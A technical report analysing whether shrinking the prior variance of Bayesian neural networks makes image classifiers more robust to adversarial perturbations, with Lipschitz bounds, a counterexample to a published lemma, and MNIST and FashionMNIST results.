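A posterior has means other than zero. To cover this case, Blaas and Roberts turn to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (an instance of Jensen's inequality), which gives

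E‖Wˡ‖ ≤ √( Σ mᵢ² + Cα² )

where C is the number of weights in the layer. The right-hand side falls when α² or the means get smaller. Strictly, this shows only that a ceiling on the expected norm comes down, and the norm underneath could still move the other way. For fixed means, however, it cannot. Write the layer as M + αZ, where M holds the means and Z holds standard Gaussian numbers. The expected norm of M + αZ is a convex function of α, and it has the same value at α and −α because Z is symmetric. Such a function is lowest at zero and never falls as α grows, whichever norm one uses.

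### The size of the bound

The network in Blaas and Roberts' experiments takes 784 pixels as input, has hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units, and gives ten outputs. A theorem of Gordon's, which *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) presents, limits the expected spectral norm of an m × n matrix of standard Gaussian numbers to √m + √n. Applied to weights drawn from the prior, it gives these limits:

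| Weights between | Matrix | Expected spectral norm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels and first hidden layer | 32 × 784 | 33.7α |
| First and second hidden layers | 64 × 32 | 13.7α |
| Second and third hidden layers | 32 × 64 | 13.7α |
| Third hidden layer and outputs | 10 × 32 | 8.8α |

Their product is about 55,000α⁴. The bound therefore falls a hundredfold with each tenfold cut in the prior variance α², from 55,000 when α² is 1 to 550 when it is 0.1 and 5.5 when it is 0.01.

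The bound falls steeply as the prior variance α² shrinks, but it starts very high. An L∞ radius of 0.1 on these images allows an L2 change ε of up to 2.8. The guarantee requires 2Lε to be smaller than the margin between two class probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the Lipschitz constant L must be below 0.18 even in the best case. The bound for the prior falls to 0.18 when α² is about 0.0018, but the trained network already did no better than guessing when α² was 0.01. Calculating directly in L∞ gives an even higher bound. The matching matrix norm is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the product of the expected norms is more than 20 million at a variance of 1.

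Blaas and Roberts knew that their conclusion depended on how tight the bound was. They wrote that if the Lipschitz constant falls only when α² is tiny, the theory merely confirms that a constant predictor has a low Lipschitz constant.

The bound is loose because it multiplies worst cases. It assumes that the direction in which one layer stretches its input the most comes out as the direction that the next layer also stretches the most. Random layers rarely line up like this. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, worked out how steep single random networks really are. They studied networks whose hidden layers all have N units, with a weight variance of 2/N everywhere except in the last layer, where it is 1. If the network has no biases and is wide enough, its L2 Lipschitz constant is, with high probability,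 within a constant factor of

√( d · ln(eL) )

where d is the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8. The product of the layer norms grows by a factor of more than 11,000, because every additional layer contributes a factor of about 2.8. An earlier paper from the same group, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), still had an upper bound that grew exponentially with depth. The newer result needs networks far wider than 32 or 64 units, so it gives no figure for Blaas and Roberts' network, but it suggests that the product of norms is a poor guide to the steepness of deep networks.

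### What the variance changes before training

The prior's average prediction is the same for every input, whatever the value of α². Each of the ten classes has its own weights and bias in the last layer, all drawn from the same distribution. Swapping the last-layer weights and biases of two classes gives an equally probable network, so each class must have an average probability of 0.1 for every input. The Lipschitz constant of this averaged function is therefore zero, whether the bound is 5.5 or 55,000. A smaller α² reduces only the bound, although Blaas and Roberts conclude that it reduces the Lipschitz constant itself. Any slope measured for this average comes from using a finite number of draws.

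Wenzel and colleagues observed this difference between single draws and their average in ResNet-20, a convolutional network. They drew weights from a Gaussian with variance 1 and ran the network on the CIFAR-10 training images. With a typical draw, the network assigned most of the probability to the same few classes regardless of the image, yet the average over 100 draws was close to uniform. They considered this a poor prior, since hardly anyone believes beforehand that nearly all images belong to the same few classes.

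The variance thus controls how steep the individual networks are, and in a ReLU network without biases it controls nothing else. Multiplying every weight in such a network by a positive number c multiplies the logits by cᴰ, where D is the number of layers, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. A draw at a variance of 0.01 is equivalent to a draw at a variance of 1 with every weight multiplied by 0.1, so with four layers its logits are 10,000 times smaller. Shrinking the logits this way shrinks the margins along with the Lipschitz constant and leaves the predicted class unchanged for every input, attacked or not.

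This changes if the network has biases drawn from the same prior as the weights. Reducing the prior's standard deviation tenfold then shrinks the last layer's biases only tenfold, but it shrinks the part of the logits that has passed from the input through all four layers 10,000-fold. At a small α², the last layer's biases therefore largely determine the predicted class. The network is very hard to attack, but only because its output is almost the same for every input.

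Before training, therefore, lowering the prior variance either leaves the robustness of a single network drawn from the prior unchanged or improves it by making the network's output nearly independent of its input. A useful gain has to come from the posterior, where the training data could keep the margins large while the prior keeps the weights small.

### Whether the posterior's weights shrink

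Blaas and Roberts try to prove that the fitted means and standard deviations shrink along with α². Let F be the first term of the ELBO, the expected log-likelihood. The gradient of the ELBO with respect to one mean is

∂F/∂mᵢ − mᵢ/α²

and at the optimum it is zero. Now lower α² while keeping the means and standard deviations where they were. The second term gets larger, so the gradient points towards zero for every mean. The gradient for every standard deviation points downwards in the same way. Blaas and Roberts infer that at the new optimum every mean is closer to zero and every standard deviation is smaller. In a corollary they combine this with the two propositions: a smaller α² gives the MFVI posterior a smaller Lipschitz constant.

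The inference is invalid. The gradient at the old optimum gives the direction of a small step in one coordinate while all the others stay fixed, but the others also move on the way to the new optimum, and the effect of each on F depends on the rest. If one weight shrinks, for example, another may have to grow to compensate. For a neural network, F also has many peaks, so the best solution at the new α² may be far from the old one.

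Linear regression provides a counterexample to the reasoning. With Gaussian noise, MFVI finds the same means as the exact posterior, and these are the coefficients of ridge regression, which is least squares with weight decay. Suppose there are ten observations of two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the noise variance is 1, and plain least squares gives the inputs weights of 1 and 0. The posterior means are then:

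| Prior variance α² | Mean of first weight | Mean of second weight | Sum of squared means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The mean of the second weight grows as the prior tightens, because the two inputs carry almost the same information and the penalty is lower when the total weight is split between them. Two online statistics texts, *Bias and variance tradeoff* and *Ridge Regression*, warn that individual coefficients can grow even though the coefficients as a whole shrink. Blaas and Roberts' lemma concerns classifiers, but their argument uses no property of F that would exclude the regression, so it would also apply there, where its conclusion is false.

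### A weaker result that holds

In the regression example, the sum of the squared means did fall. Something similar is true of MFVI in general. The result below is not in Blaas and Roberts' paper, and its derivation is new to this report.

Let R be the sum of all squared means and all variances:

R = Σ (mᵢ² + sᵢ²)

Collecting everything in the ELBO that does not involve α² into a function G of the means and standard deviations gives

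ELBO = G − R/(2α²) + a constant

where the constant depends on α² but not on the fit. Take two prior variances, a larger one α₁² and a smaller one α₂², and let G₁, R₁ and G₂, R₂ be the values at their respective global optima. Each optimum is at least as good as the other one under its own prior:

G₁ − R₁/(2α₁²) ≥ G₂ − R₂/(2α₁²)

G₂ − R₂/(2α₂²) ≥ G₁ − R₁/(2α₂²)

Adding the two inequalities cancels G₁ and G₂ and leaves

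(R₁ − R₂) · (1/α₂² − 1/α₁²) ≥ 0

The second bracket is positive because α₂² is the smaller variance, so R₁ is at least as large as R₂. This means R cannot rise when the prior variance falls.

This also limits the Lipschitz constant. Let R_l be the part of R that belongs to the weight matrix of layer l. By the same use of Jensen's inequality as before, the expected norm of that layer is at most √R_l. The product of several positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are all equal, so for D layers of weights and activations with Lipschitz constant 1,

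E‖W¹‖ · … · E‖Wᴰ‖ ≤ (R/D)^(D/2)

The left-hand side can rise as α² falls, even though the right-hand side cannot, because the distribution of R across layers can change. For example, if the R-values of a two-layer network go from 9 and 1 to 4 and 4, their total falls from 10 to 8 and the upper bound on the right falls from 5 to 4, but the product of their square roots on the left rises from 3 to 4.

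The ceiling is also far above the bound from the spectral norms. If the posterior equaled the prior at a variance of 1, R would be the number of weights and biases in Blaas and Roberts' network, 29,642. The ceiling would then be about 55 million, a thousand times the figure from Gordon's theorem.

The comparison also assumes that training finds the global optimum, which nobody can check for a neural network. The comparison still holds for a local optimum that moves smoothly as α² changes, because for a small change the old and new optima are each the best point in a shared neighbourhood for their own value of α². It does not cover two training runs that end at unrelated optima.

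Blaas and Roberts had no result on how fast the Lipschitz constant falls. Comparing the optimum with the prior itself gives a rate for the means. Setting q equal to the prior makes the KL term zero, and the optimum has to be at least as good as that choice. Since a log-likelihood for class labels is never positive, the KL term at the optimum can be no larger than ℓ₀, the expected total training loss of networks drawn from the prior. That term is at least Σmᵢ²/(2α²), so

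Σ mᵢ² ≤ 2α² ℓ₀

When α² is small, networks drawn from the prior give all ten classes nearly equal probability, so the loss is about 2.3 per image. With 5,000 training images, the sum of the squared means is then at most about 23,000α². The means must therefore shrink to zero at least as fast as α.

However, a classifier that fits its data cannot be arbitrarily flat. If two training images a distance d apart belong to different classes, and the BNN gives each correct class a probability of at least 0.9, the probability of the first image's class must fall from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1 over that distance. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 0.8/d. Dirksen and colleagues describe a broader conjecture, since proved for a large class of models, that a network that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has far more parameters than training examples.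 Wenzel and colleagues found that a prior variance of 0.001 was too small for ResNet-20, which predicted poorly at every setting of their sampler.

### One variance at different widths

The effect of a given value of α² depends on the network's size. A unit with n inputs sums n weighted values, so the variance of the sum grows with nα². In a wide layer, even modest weights add up to a large signal, and the effect multiplies from layer to layer.

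*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a prior variance of 1 on every parameter. Even with an input of zero, the output has a standard deviation on the order of 1,000. A calculation for ReLU units gives a similar figure. In the first hidden layer only the biases contribute, so the variance before the activation is 1. ReLU halves the average squared value, the next layer adds up 50 such values, and its bias adds 1, so each later layer multiplies the variance by 25 and adds 1. The variances are 1, 26, 651 and 16,276 in the hidden layers and about 407,000 at the output, a standard deviation of about 640.

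The usual remedy is to divide the prior variance by the number of inputs to the layer. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that if a network has one hidden layer of H units and an output-weight variance of c/H, for some constant c, its prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process as H goes to infinity. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the result to the central limit theorem, since the output is a sum of many independent terms with bounded variance. Others later extended the result to deep networks, including convolutional networks and networks with attention layers. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) explains that the scaling keeps the variance of the output from vanishing or exploding.

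*Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) adds that Neal's reasoning does not apply to the weights between the input and the first hidden layer, because the number of inputs is fixed by the data and does not grow with the network. In practice, the scaling matters more than the infinite limit itself. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) points out that infinitely wide networks perform worse than finite ones.

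Blaas and Roberts use one prior variance, α², for the whole network. Setting each layer's variance to one over its number of inputs would instead give about 0.0013 for the weights on the 784 pixels, 0.031 for the weights after each layer of 32 units, and 0.016 for those after the layer of 64. By this standard, a uniform variance of 0.01 is about eight times too large for the first weight matrix and about a third of the scaled value for the second and fourth. Changing α² scales every layer's variance by the same factor, so the mismatch between layers remains.

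With the scaled variances, the bound from Gordon's theorem is about 7.7, compared with 55,000 for a uniform variance of 1. The bound is about 220 if the first matrix keeps a variance of 1, following Neal's reasoning. Making the hidden layers ten times wider at a uniform variance of 1 raises the bound from 55,000 to 1.8 million, and the designer would have to lower α² to about 0.18 to bring it back to 55,000. A prior variance that works well in one network therefore doesn't indicate the right value for another unless both are expressed relative to the widths of the layers.

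## Prior variance tested on MNIST and FashionMNIST

Whether a small prior variance makes a trained BNN harder to attack depends on how the margins change as the weights shrink, which the theory does not predict. Blaas and Roberts therefore trained the same network with prior variances of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and attacked each version. The posterior's estimated Lipschitz constant fell with the variance, as they had predicted, but robust accuracy did not rise correspondingly.

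### The set-up

They took 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and FashionMNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used the small fully connected network described above, fitted the posterior by MFVI for 100 passes through the training data, and predicted with 100 weight samples. They averaged every result over five random seeds.

Blaas and Roberts ran three versions of a PGD attack with 20 steps and an L∞ radius of 0.1, and reported only the strongest. Two versions followed the average of the sampled networks' gradients, one using only its sign and the other its actual value. The third attacked a single network whose weights were the posterior means. Averaging the gradients makes the attack weaker, and Feng and colleagues warn against it, so the reported robust accuracies may be too high.

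To estimate the Lipschitz constant, they compared the outputs g for every pair of test images and took the largest ratio:

max ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

With 1,000 images there are 499,500 pairs. The true constant is at least as large as this estimate. It may be much larger, because two test images are usually much further apart than an image and its attacked version, so the estimate can miss a steep slope close to an image. Blaas and Roberts also computed the estimate on the logits, to make the differences clearer, but their proofs concern the averaged class probabilities.

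These are the results for MNIST:

| | α² = 0.01 | α² = 0.1 | α² = 1 | α² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy (%) | 11.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Test accuracy without attack (%) | 10.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Estimated Lipschitz constant, prior, L2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 126.2 | 13,416.7 |
| Estimated Lipschitz constant, posterior, L2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Estimated Lipschitz constant, posterior, L∞ | 0.0 | 28.4 | 55.8 | 224.7 |
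| Adversarial loss | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 18.5 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 10.0 | 23.6 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| Predictions unchanged by the attack (%) | 100.0 | 28.3 | 35.7 | 25.4 |

And these are the results for FashionMNIST:

| | α² = 0.01 | α² = 0.1 | α² = 1 | α² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy (%) | 10.5 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 87.9 |
| Test accuracy without attack (%) | 8.8 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 80.5 |
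| Estimated Lipschitz constant, prior, L2 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 203.3 | 20,818.4 |
| Estimated Lipschitz constant, posterior, L2 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 32.3 |
| Estimated Lipschitz constant, posterior, L∞ | 0.0 | 26.8 | 75.3 | 177.4 |
| Adversarial loss | 2.3 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Predictions unchanged by the attack (%) | 100.0 | 16.0 | 17.1 | 18.2 |

The last row of each table gives what Blaas and Roberts call net adversarial accuracy, the share of images that kept their original prediction, whether it was right or wrong. On FashionMNIST with a prior variance of 0.1, for example, the attack left 16.0% of predictions unchanged, but the network classified only 6.2% of images correctly afterwards, so most of the unchanged predictions were wrong from the start.

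### A network that ignores its input

With a prior variance of 0.01, the BNN learned nothing. Its adversarial loss was 2.3, about ln 10, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. The MFVI posterior had collapsed to the prior, so the network's predictions did not depend on the image and no attack could change them.

This useless network has the lowest adversarial loss in both tables, and on FashionMNIST its robust accuracy of 8.8% equals the best result of any trained BNN. A reader who included it in the comparison but ignored clean accuracy would conclude that the smallest variance was the most robust.

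Feng and colleagues summarise the experiment as a trade-off in which small priors give a small Lipschitz constant and better robustness but cannot fit the data, and large priors do the opposite. This describes the result at a variance of 0.01 but not at the other three. With a variance of 0.1, the MNIST network fitted 99.7% of its training images and was nearly as accurate on clean test images as the best network, yet it was less robust to attacks than the network with a variance of 1. On FashionMNIST, robust accuracy among the three working networks was lowest at 0.1 and highest at 10, the opposite of what would be expected if smaller variances improved robustness. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* cites the experiment for the narrower result that the Lipschitz constant rises with the prior variance, and both tables agree with this.

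### How much the prior still matters after training

Under the prior, each tenfold increase in variance raised the estimated Lipschitz constant roughly a hundredfold, the same rate as the theoretical bound for this network.

After training, the same tenfold increase raised the L2 estimate only two- to fourfold. On MNIST with a variance of 0.1, training raised the estimate from 0.9 to 3.7, because a network cannot separate the digits without responding to them. With a variance of 10, training lowered it about 400-fold. The training data evidently influenced the BNN's steepness far more than the prior did, at least once the prior was wide enough for the network to learn. The training procedure may also have contributed, because if the weights start small, 100 passes may not be enough for them to reach the sizes that a wide prior allows.

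The posterior estimates still support Blaas and Roberts' main prediction. They rise with the variance at every step, on both datasets and in both norms.

### Which differences exceed chance

If p is the measured accuracy, its standard error on 1,000 test images is

√( p(1 − p)/1000 )

This is about 1.5 percentage points for an accuracy of 30.9% and 0.9 points for one of 8.8%. Averaging over five seeds does not reduce it if all five runs use the same test images. The differences in robust accuracy then compare as follows:

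| Comparison of prior variances | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 0.1 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, 1 and 10 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| MNIST, 0.1 and 10 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| FashionMNIST, 10 and 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| FashionMNIST, 10 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The calculation treats the two accuracies in each row as independent, but both were measured on the same images, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller. On MNIST, the advantage of a variance of 1 is clearly larger than the choice of test images could explain. The FashionMNIST differences are borderline or negligible.

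Results also vary between training runs, and Blaas and Roberts report only averages over seeds. If the robust accuracy of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points, the 7.3-point advantage of a prior variance of 1 over 0.1 would be only two standard errors. That much variation is possible, since Feng and colleagues report that robust accuracy at small radii depends substantially on the random seed, and the radius here, 0.1, is a third of the usual one for MNIST.

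### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

Blaas and Roberts suggest two reasons why a lower Lipschitz constant did not lead to higher robust accuracy. One is that their attacks give only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a stronger attack might change the ranking. The other, which they find more interesting, is that the margin may have changed along with the Lipschitz constant.

No attack can succeed within a radius equal to the margin between logits divided by twice the Lipschitz constant. With the L∞ estimates for MNIST, a guarantee at radius 0.1 would need a margin of more than 5.7 at a variance of 0.1, 11.2 at a variance of 1 and 44.9 at a variance of 10. The required margins may be higher, because the estimates may be too low. If the margins grew in proportion to the Lipschitz constant, the network with a variance of 10 would be as robust as the one with a variance of 0.1. Blaas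 and Roberts did not report the margins, so their tables do not show how the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant changed.

The margin explanation is compatible with adversarial loss mostly rising with the Lipschitz constant, which was their reason for doubting it. When a network confidently misclassifies an image, the cross-entropy is close to the gap between its highest logit and the logit of the correct class. Doubling every logit doubles both this gap and the Lipschitz constant, so the loss on these images roughly doubles without any prediction changing. If a larger prior variance mainly increased the scale of the logits, one would therefore see adversarial loss rise with no consistent change in robust accuracy.

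The MNIST figures allow a rough check. Suppose that images which survive the attack add almost nothing to the adversarial loss. Dividing the loss by the share of misclassified images then gives the average loss on those images:

| | α² = 0.1 | α² = 1 | α² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per misclassified image | 4.7 | 9.6 | 23.3 |
| Typical probability of the correct class | 1 in 110 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 13 billion |
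| Estimated Lipschitz constant, posterior, L2 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 32.6 |

On MNIST, the loss per misclassified image and the Lipschitz constant both doubled as the prior variance rose from 0.1 to 1, as they would under pure rescaling. Between 1 and 10, the loss rose 2.4-fold and the Lipschitz constant 4.3-fold, so something besides the scale must have changed. On FashionMNIST, the loss fell slightly over that range while the Lipschitz constant rose 2.5-fold.

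A small prior variance seems to make a BNN less confident in its mistakes, which could help a system that acts on the predicted probabilities. But this is a different benefit from resisting the attack, and with a variance of 0.1, the MNIST network still misclassified about three quarters of the attacked images.

### When rescaling does change predictions

Rescaling all the weights can change the class a BNN predicts, because a BNN averages its networks' probabilities rather than their logits. It cannot change the class predicted by a single ReLU network without biases. Suppose a BNN averages three networks on a two-class problem, and the first class's logit minus the second's is 3, −1 and −1 in the three networks. Halving all the logits gives the first class an average probability of 0.52, so the BNN predicts that class. Multiplying them by ten instead pushes each network's probabilities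 close to 0 or 1, so the first class's average falls to 0.33 and the BNN predicts the second class.

At a small scale, one network that strongly favors a class can outweigh two that weakly favor another, while at a large scale the BNN's prediction is close to a majority vote. The scale can therefore move the class boundary only where the sampled networks disagree.

Biases are another exception. To preserve the boundaries when every weight is multiplied by c, the biases in the first layer must be multiplied by c, those in the second by c², and so on. A single prior variance for the whole network does not scale the biases this way.

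Both exceptions apply to Blaas and Roberts' BNN, which has biases and averages 100 networks. The prior variance could therefore affect its robust accuracy, but the exceptions do not imply that a smaller variance is better.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

The role of scale is easiest to see in networks with random weights. Consider a linear function f(x) = w·x whose d weights point in a random direction. In high dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to any given input, so the output is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The gradient is w itself. Moving against it changes the sign of the output after a distance of

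|w·x| / ‖w‖ ≈ ‖x‖ / √d

The size of w cancels exactly because larger weights make the function steeper but also move its output further from zero.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any draw of the weights, a change to the input x of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output, and gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a change. They point out that the variance of the weights does not affect the result.

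Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that the layers become narrower. They showed that a random network of fixed depth is nearly linear in a fairly large region around an input, so the argument for linear functions still applies. The proof needs layers much wider than those of Blaas and Roberts' network, so it gives no exact figure for that network. For a rough estimate, a typical MNIST digit with pixels between 0 and 1 has an L2 norm of about 9, and dividing this by √784 = 28 gives a distance of about 0.3. This is equivalent to changing every pixel by little more than 1% of its range. An L∞ radius of 0.1 allows nearly ten times as much.

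Apart from the biases, a BNN's zero-mean Gaussian prior is essentially this distribution, so lowering α² does not make the networks that the BNN averages more robust. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that random networks are nearly constant if their depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, which rules out adversarial examples. Like the BNN with a variance of 0.01, such networks are robust only because their outputs hardly depend on the input.

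These results are for random networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks behave the same way. In a small experiment on this question, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d = 1, which gives each image a norm of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away. Training had apparently left the networks somewhat more robust than the formula for random networks would suggest, but still easy to attack.

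### Where smaller weights can help

Training can upset the balance between margin and steepness if it changes the weights along only some directions in the input space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks whose training images all lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Changing the weights in directions perpendicular to that subspace doesn't affect the training loss, so training without weight decay leaves those parts of the weights at their random starting values.

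An attacker can still use them. If the input has d dimensions, ℓ of them perpendicular to the data, and k of the m hidden units are active for a given image, then with high probability the gradient in the perpendicular directions has a norm of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

This holds when the starting weights have the standard size and training changes only the first layer. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the steeper the network can be in directions that carry no information about the class. Real images fit the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of MNIST's 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%.

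Smaller weights improve robustness here because weight decay shrinks the unused parts of the weights while the training loss maintains the useful ones. The network therefore becomes less steep without its margin shrinking in proportion. Melamed and colleagues proved that sufficiently strong weight decay, or smaller starting weights, can make their two-layer networks significantly more robust to changes perpendicular to the data. Their experiments suggest that the effect may extend to deeper networks.

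MFVI with a zero-mean Gaussian prior also pulls the means towards zero, so a small α² could plausibly help against attacks that leave the data subspace, but not against others. This benefit could be outweighed if the prior also shrank the useful weights, which could explain why robust accuracy on MNIST peaked at a variance of 1. However, Blaas and Roberts did not separate the perpendicular part of their attacks from the rest, and other explanations fit the results from the only three working variances equally well. They also tested no variance between 0.01, where the network failed to learn, and 0.1, where it fitted nearly every MNIST training image, although the influences of the prior and the data are most evenly balanced in that range.

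### A later test

Most later work has not varied the prior variance. Feng and colleagues set it to 1 in their main MFVI experiments, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* uses a variance of 1 for all weights and biases in a mean-field example on MNIST.

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and number of training passes. They used convolutional networks and attack radii ranging from very small to the usual sizes. At small radii, robust accuracy varied widely with these settings and with the random seed, but BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. At the largest radius, the settings made almost no difference because every network was easy to attack.

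This fits the contrast between Blaas and Roberts' two datasets. They used a radius of 0.1, which is small for MNIST but usual for FashionMNIST. The trained BNNs' robust accuracy ranged from 20.5% to 30.9% on MNIST, but only from 6.2% to 8.8% on FashionMNIST. At that radius, Feng and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 5.5% for a convolutional BNN fitted by MFVI and 8.0% for an ordinary network with the same architecture. Blaas and Roberts did not compare their BNNs with an ordinary network, so their experiment cannot show whether any of the BNNs was more robust.

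Feng and colleagues plotted only the highest and lowest robust accuracy across all the settings they tried, so their plot does not isolate the effect of the prior variance. Blaas and Roberts called for tests on more datasets and for exact verification in place of attacks. They also said they were repeating their analysis with HMC.

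## The argument that a wide prior makes attack gradients vanish

Blaas and Roberts wanted a small prior variance so that every network in the posterior would respond weakly to changes in its input. The argument for a wide prior relies instead on a theorem about the average of the networks. The individual networks can have large gradients, provided that these cancel when the BNN averages them. The average gradient then gives an attacker no direction in which to change the input.

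Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, stated the theorem for a BNN with unlimited width and unlimited training data. At almost every point x on the data manifold,

E[ ∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ) ] = 0

where E averages over the posterior and ℓ(x, y; θ) is the loss of the single network with weights θ. This is the average of the networks' separate gradients, not the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. In the limit that the theorem describes, the two coincide at x, because all the networks give the correct class the same probability there and therefore count equally in both.

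### How the slopes cancel

The proof starts from earlier results on very wide networks, which show that training with unlimited data brings the loss to its minimum everywhere on the data manifold. All the networks in the posterior then give the same outputs on the manifold and can differ only off it. Moving along the manifold does not change a network's loss, so any gradient of the loss must point off the manifold.

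If the data filled the whole input space around x, there would be no such direction, and no small change could fool the network. Carbone and colleagues conclude that in this limit, gradient attacks can succeed only because the data occupy fewer dimensions than the input space.

The training data do not constrain the network off the manifold. Suppose a network has gradient v at x. One can add to its output a function that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around x, but has gradient −2v at x. The new function fits the data equally well and has gradient −v at x. A wide enough network can approximate any such function with some other weight setting θ′.

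The prior matters in the last step. The two settings have the same likelihood, so they have the same posterior density if the prior gives them the same density. Carbone and colleagues therefore assume an uninformative prior, and write that a uniform distribution or a wide Gaussian would serve. For a Gaussian prior with variance α², the ratio of the two posterior densities is

p(θ′ | D) / p(θ | D) = exp( −(‖θ′‖² − ‖θ‖²) / (2α²) )

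Suppose the squared weights of θ′ sum to 20 more than those of θ. With a prior variance of 1, θ′ has only about 1/22,000 of the density of θ, so their gradients hardly cancel. With a variance of 10 the ratio is 0.37, and with a variance of 100 it is 0.90. A tilt confined to a small ball probably needs large weights, so such gaps are plausible. The proof therefore needs a large α², the opposite of what Blaas and Roberts advise.

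### Why a partner is not enough

Even a uniform prior would not complete the proof. A single weight setting has probability zero under a continuous posterior, so the average gradient depends on the total probability of settings with gradients near v compared with that of settings with gradients near −v. One function may arise from a much larger region of weight space than the function with the opposite gradient, and then their gradients do not cancel even if the density is the same everywhere.

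The same six researchers took up this gap in a longer paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). They write that in 2020 they proved that the partner exists and used it to conjecture that the average vanishes under a wide enough prior. They add that averaging over an arbitrary distribution would not have this effect.

An earlier version of the longer paper assumed a flat prior over functions, meaning that shifting a set of functions leaves its probability unchanged. This makes every slope off the manifold equally probable. But slopes can be any real number, and no probability distribution is uniform over the whole real line, so the average slope, which should be zero, is undefined. A wide Gaussian prior on the weights is a proper distribution, but it isn't flat over functions.

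The assumption of zero loss causes a separate difficulty, because it would make the gradient vanish even for an ordinary network. Cross-entropy is zero only when the correct class has a probability of one. No probability can exceed one, so a smooth network that assigns this probability at x is at a maximum there, and its gradient is zero in every direction. Averaging over networks would therefore add nothing. Cancellation matters only if the networks agree on a probability below one, for example because the labels are noisy, or if the theorem concerns the networks' outputs rather than their loss. Bortolussi and colleagues work mainly with the outputs.

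### The extension to infinitely wide networks

Bortolussi and colleagues drop the flat prior in the current version of their paper. They treat the infinitely wide BNN as a Gaussian process, whose gradient is also a Gaussian process with a mean they can calculate. They prove that this mean is zero in directions off the data manifold.

Their prior has the usual width scaling, with a variance of σ_w²/d for weights from the d inputs, σ_w²/n for weights from the n hidden units, and σ_b² for biases. Neither σ_w² nor σ_b² has to be large, but the proof needs a stronger assumption about the data, that the manifold is a linear subspace of the input space.

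Under that assumption, a short symmetry argument gives the same result without infinite width. Suppose that the first-layer weights have independent zero-mean Gaussian priors with equal variances. Split each unit's incoming weights into a part u along the subspace and a part r perpendicular to it. The training images lie in the subspace, so r never affects how well the network fits them, and under this prior r is independent of u and of all the other weights. The exact posterior for r is therefore the same as its prior, which is symmetric about zero. Reversing the sign of r in every unit gives an equally probable network, and has the same effect as replacing the input x + v with x − v, for any v perpendicular to the subspace. The averaged prediction g therefore satisfies

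g(x + v) = g(x − v)

A function with this symmetry can't have a nonzero slope at v = 0. The argument holds for any network width, amount of data and prior variance, so the gradients cancel even without a wide prior when the data lie in a linear subspace.

The prior variance does affect how much the networks disagree once the input leaves the subspace. A perpendicular change v shifts the input to each first-layer unit by r·v, which has a standard deviation of α‖v‖. If an attacker moves every MNIST pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, an L2 change of 2.8, on average about 2.5 of that length lies in the 631 directions that, by Melamed and colleagues' count, hold only 5% of the data's variance. Treating those directions as entirely unused gives these standard deviations for the shift:

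| Prior variance α² | Standard deviation of the shift in each first-layer unit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.9 |

A wide prior leaves the slope of the average at zero but makes the individual networks more erratic a short distance from the data.

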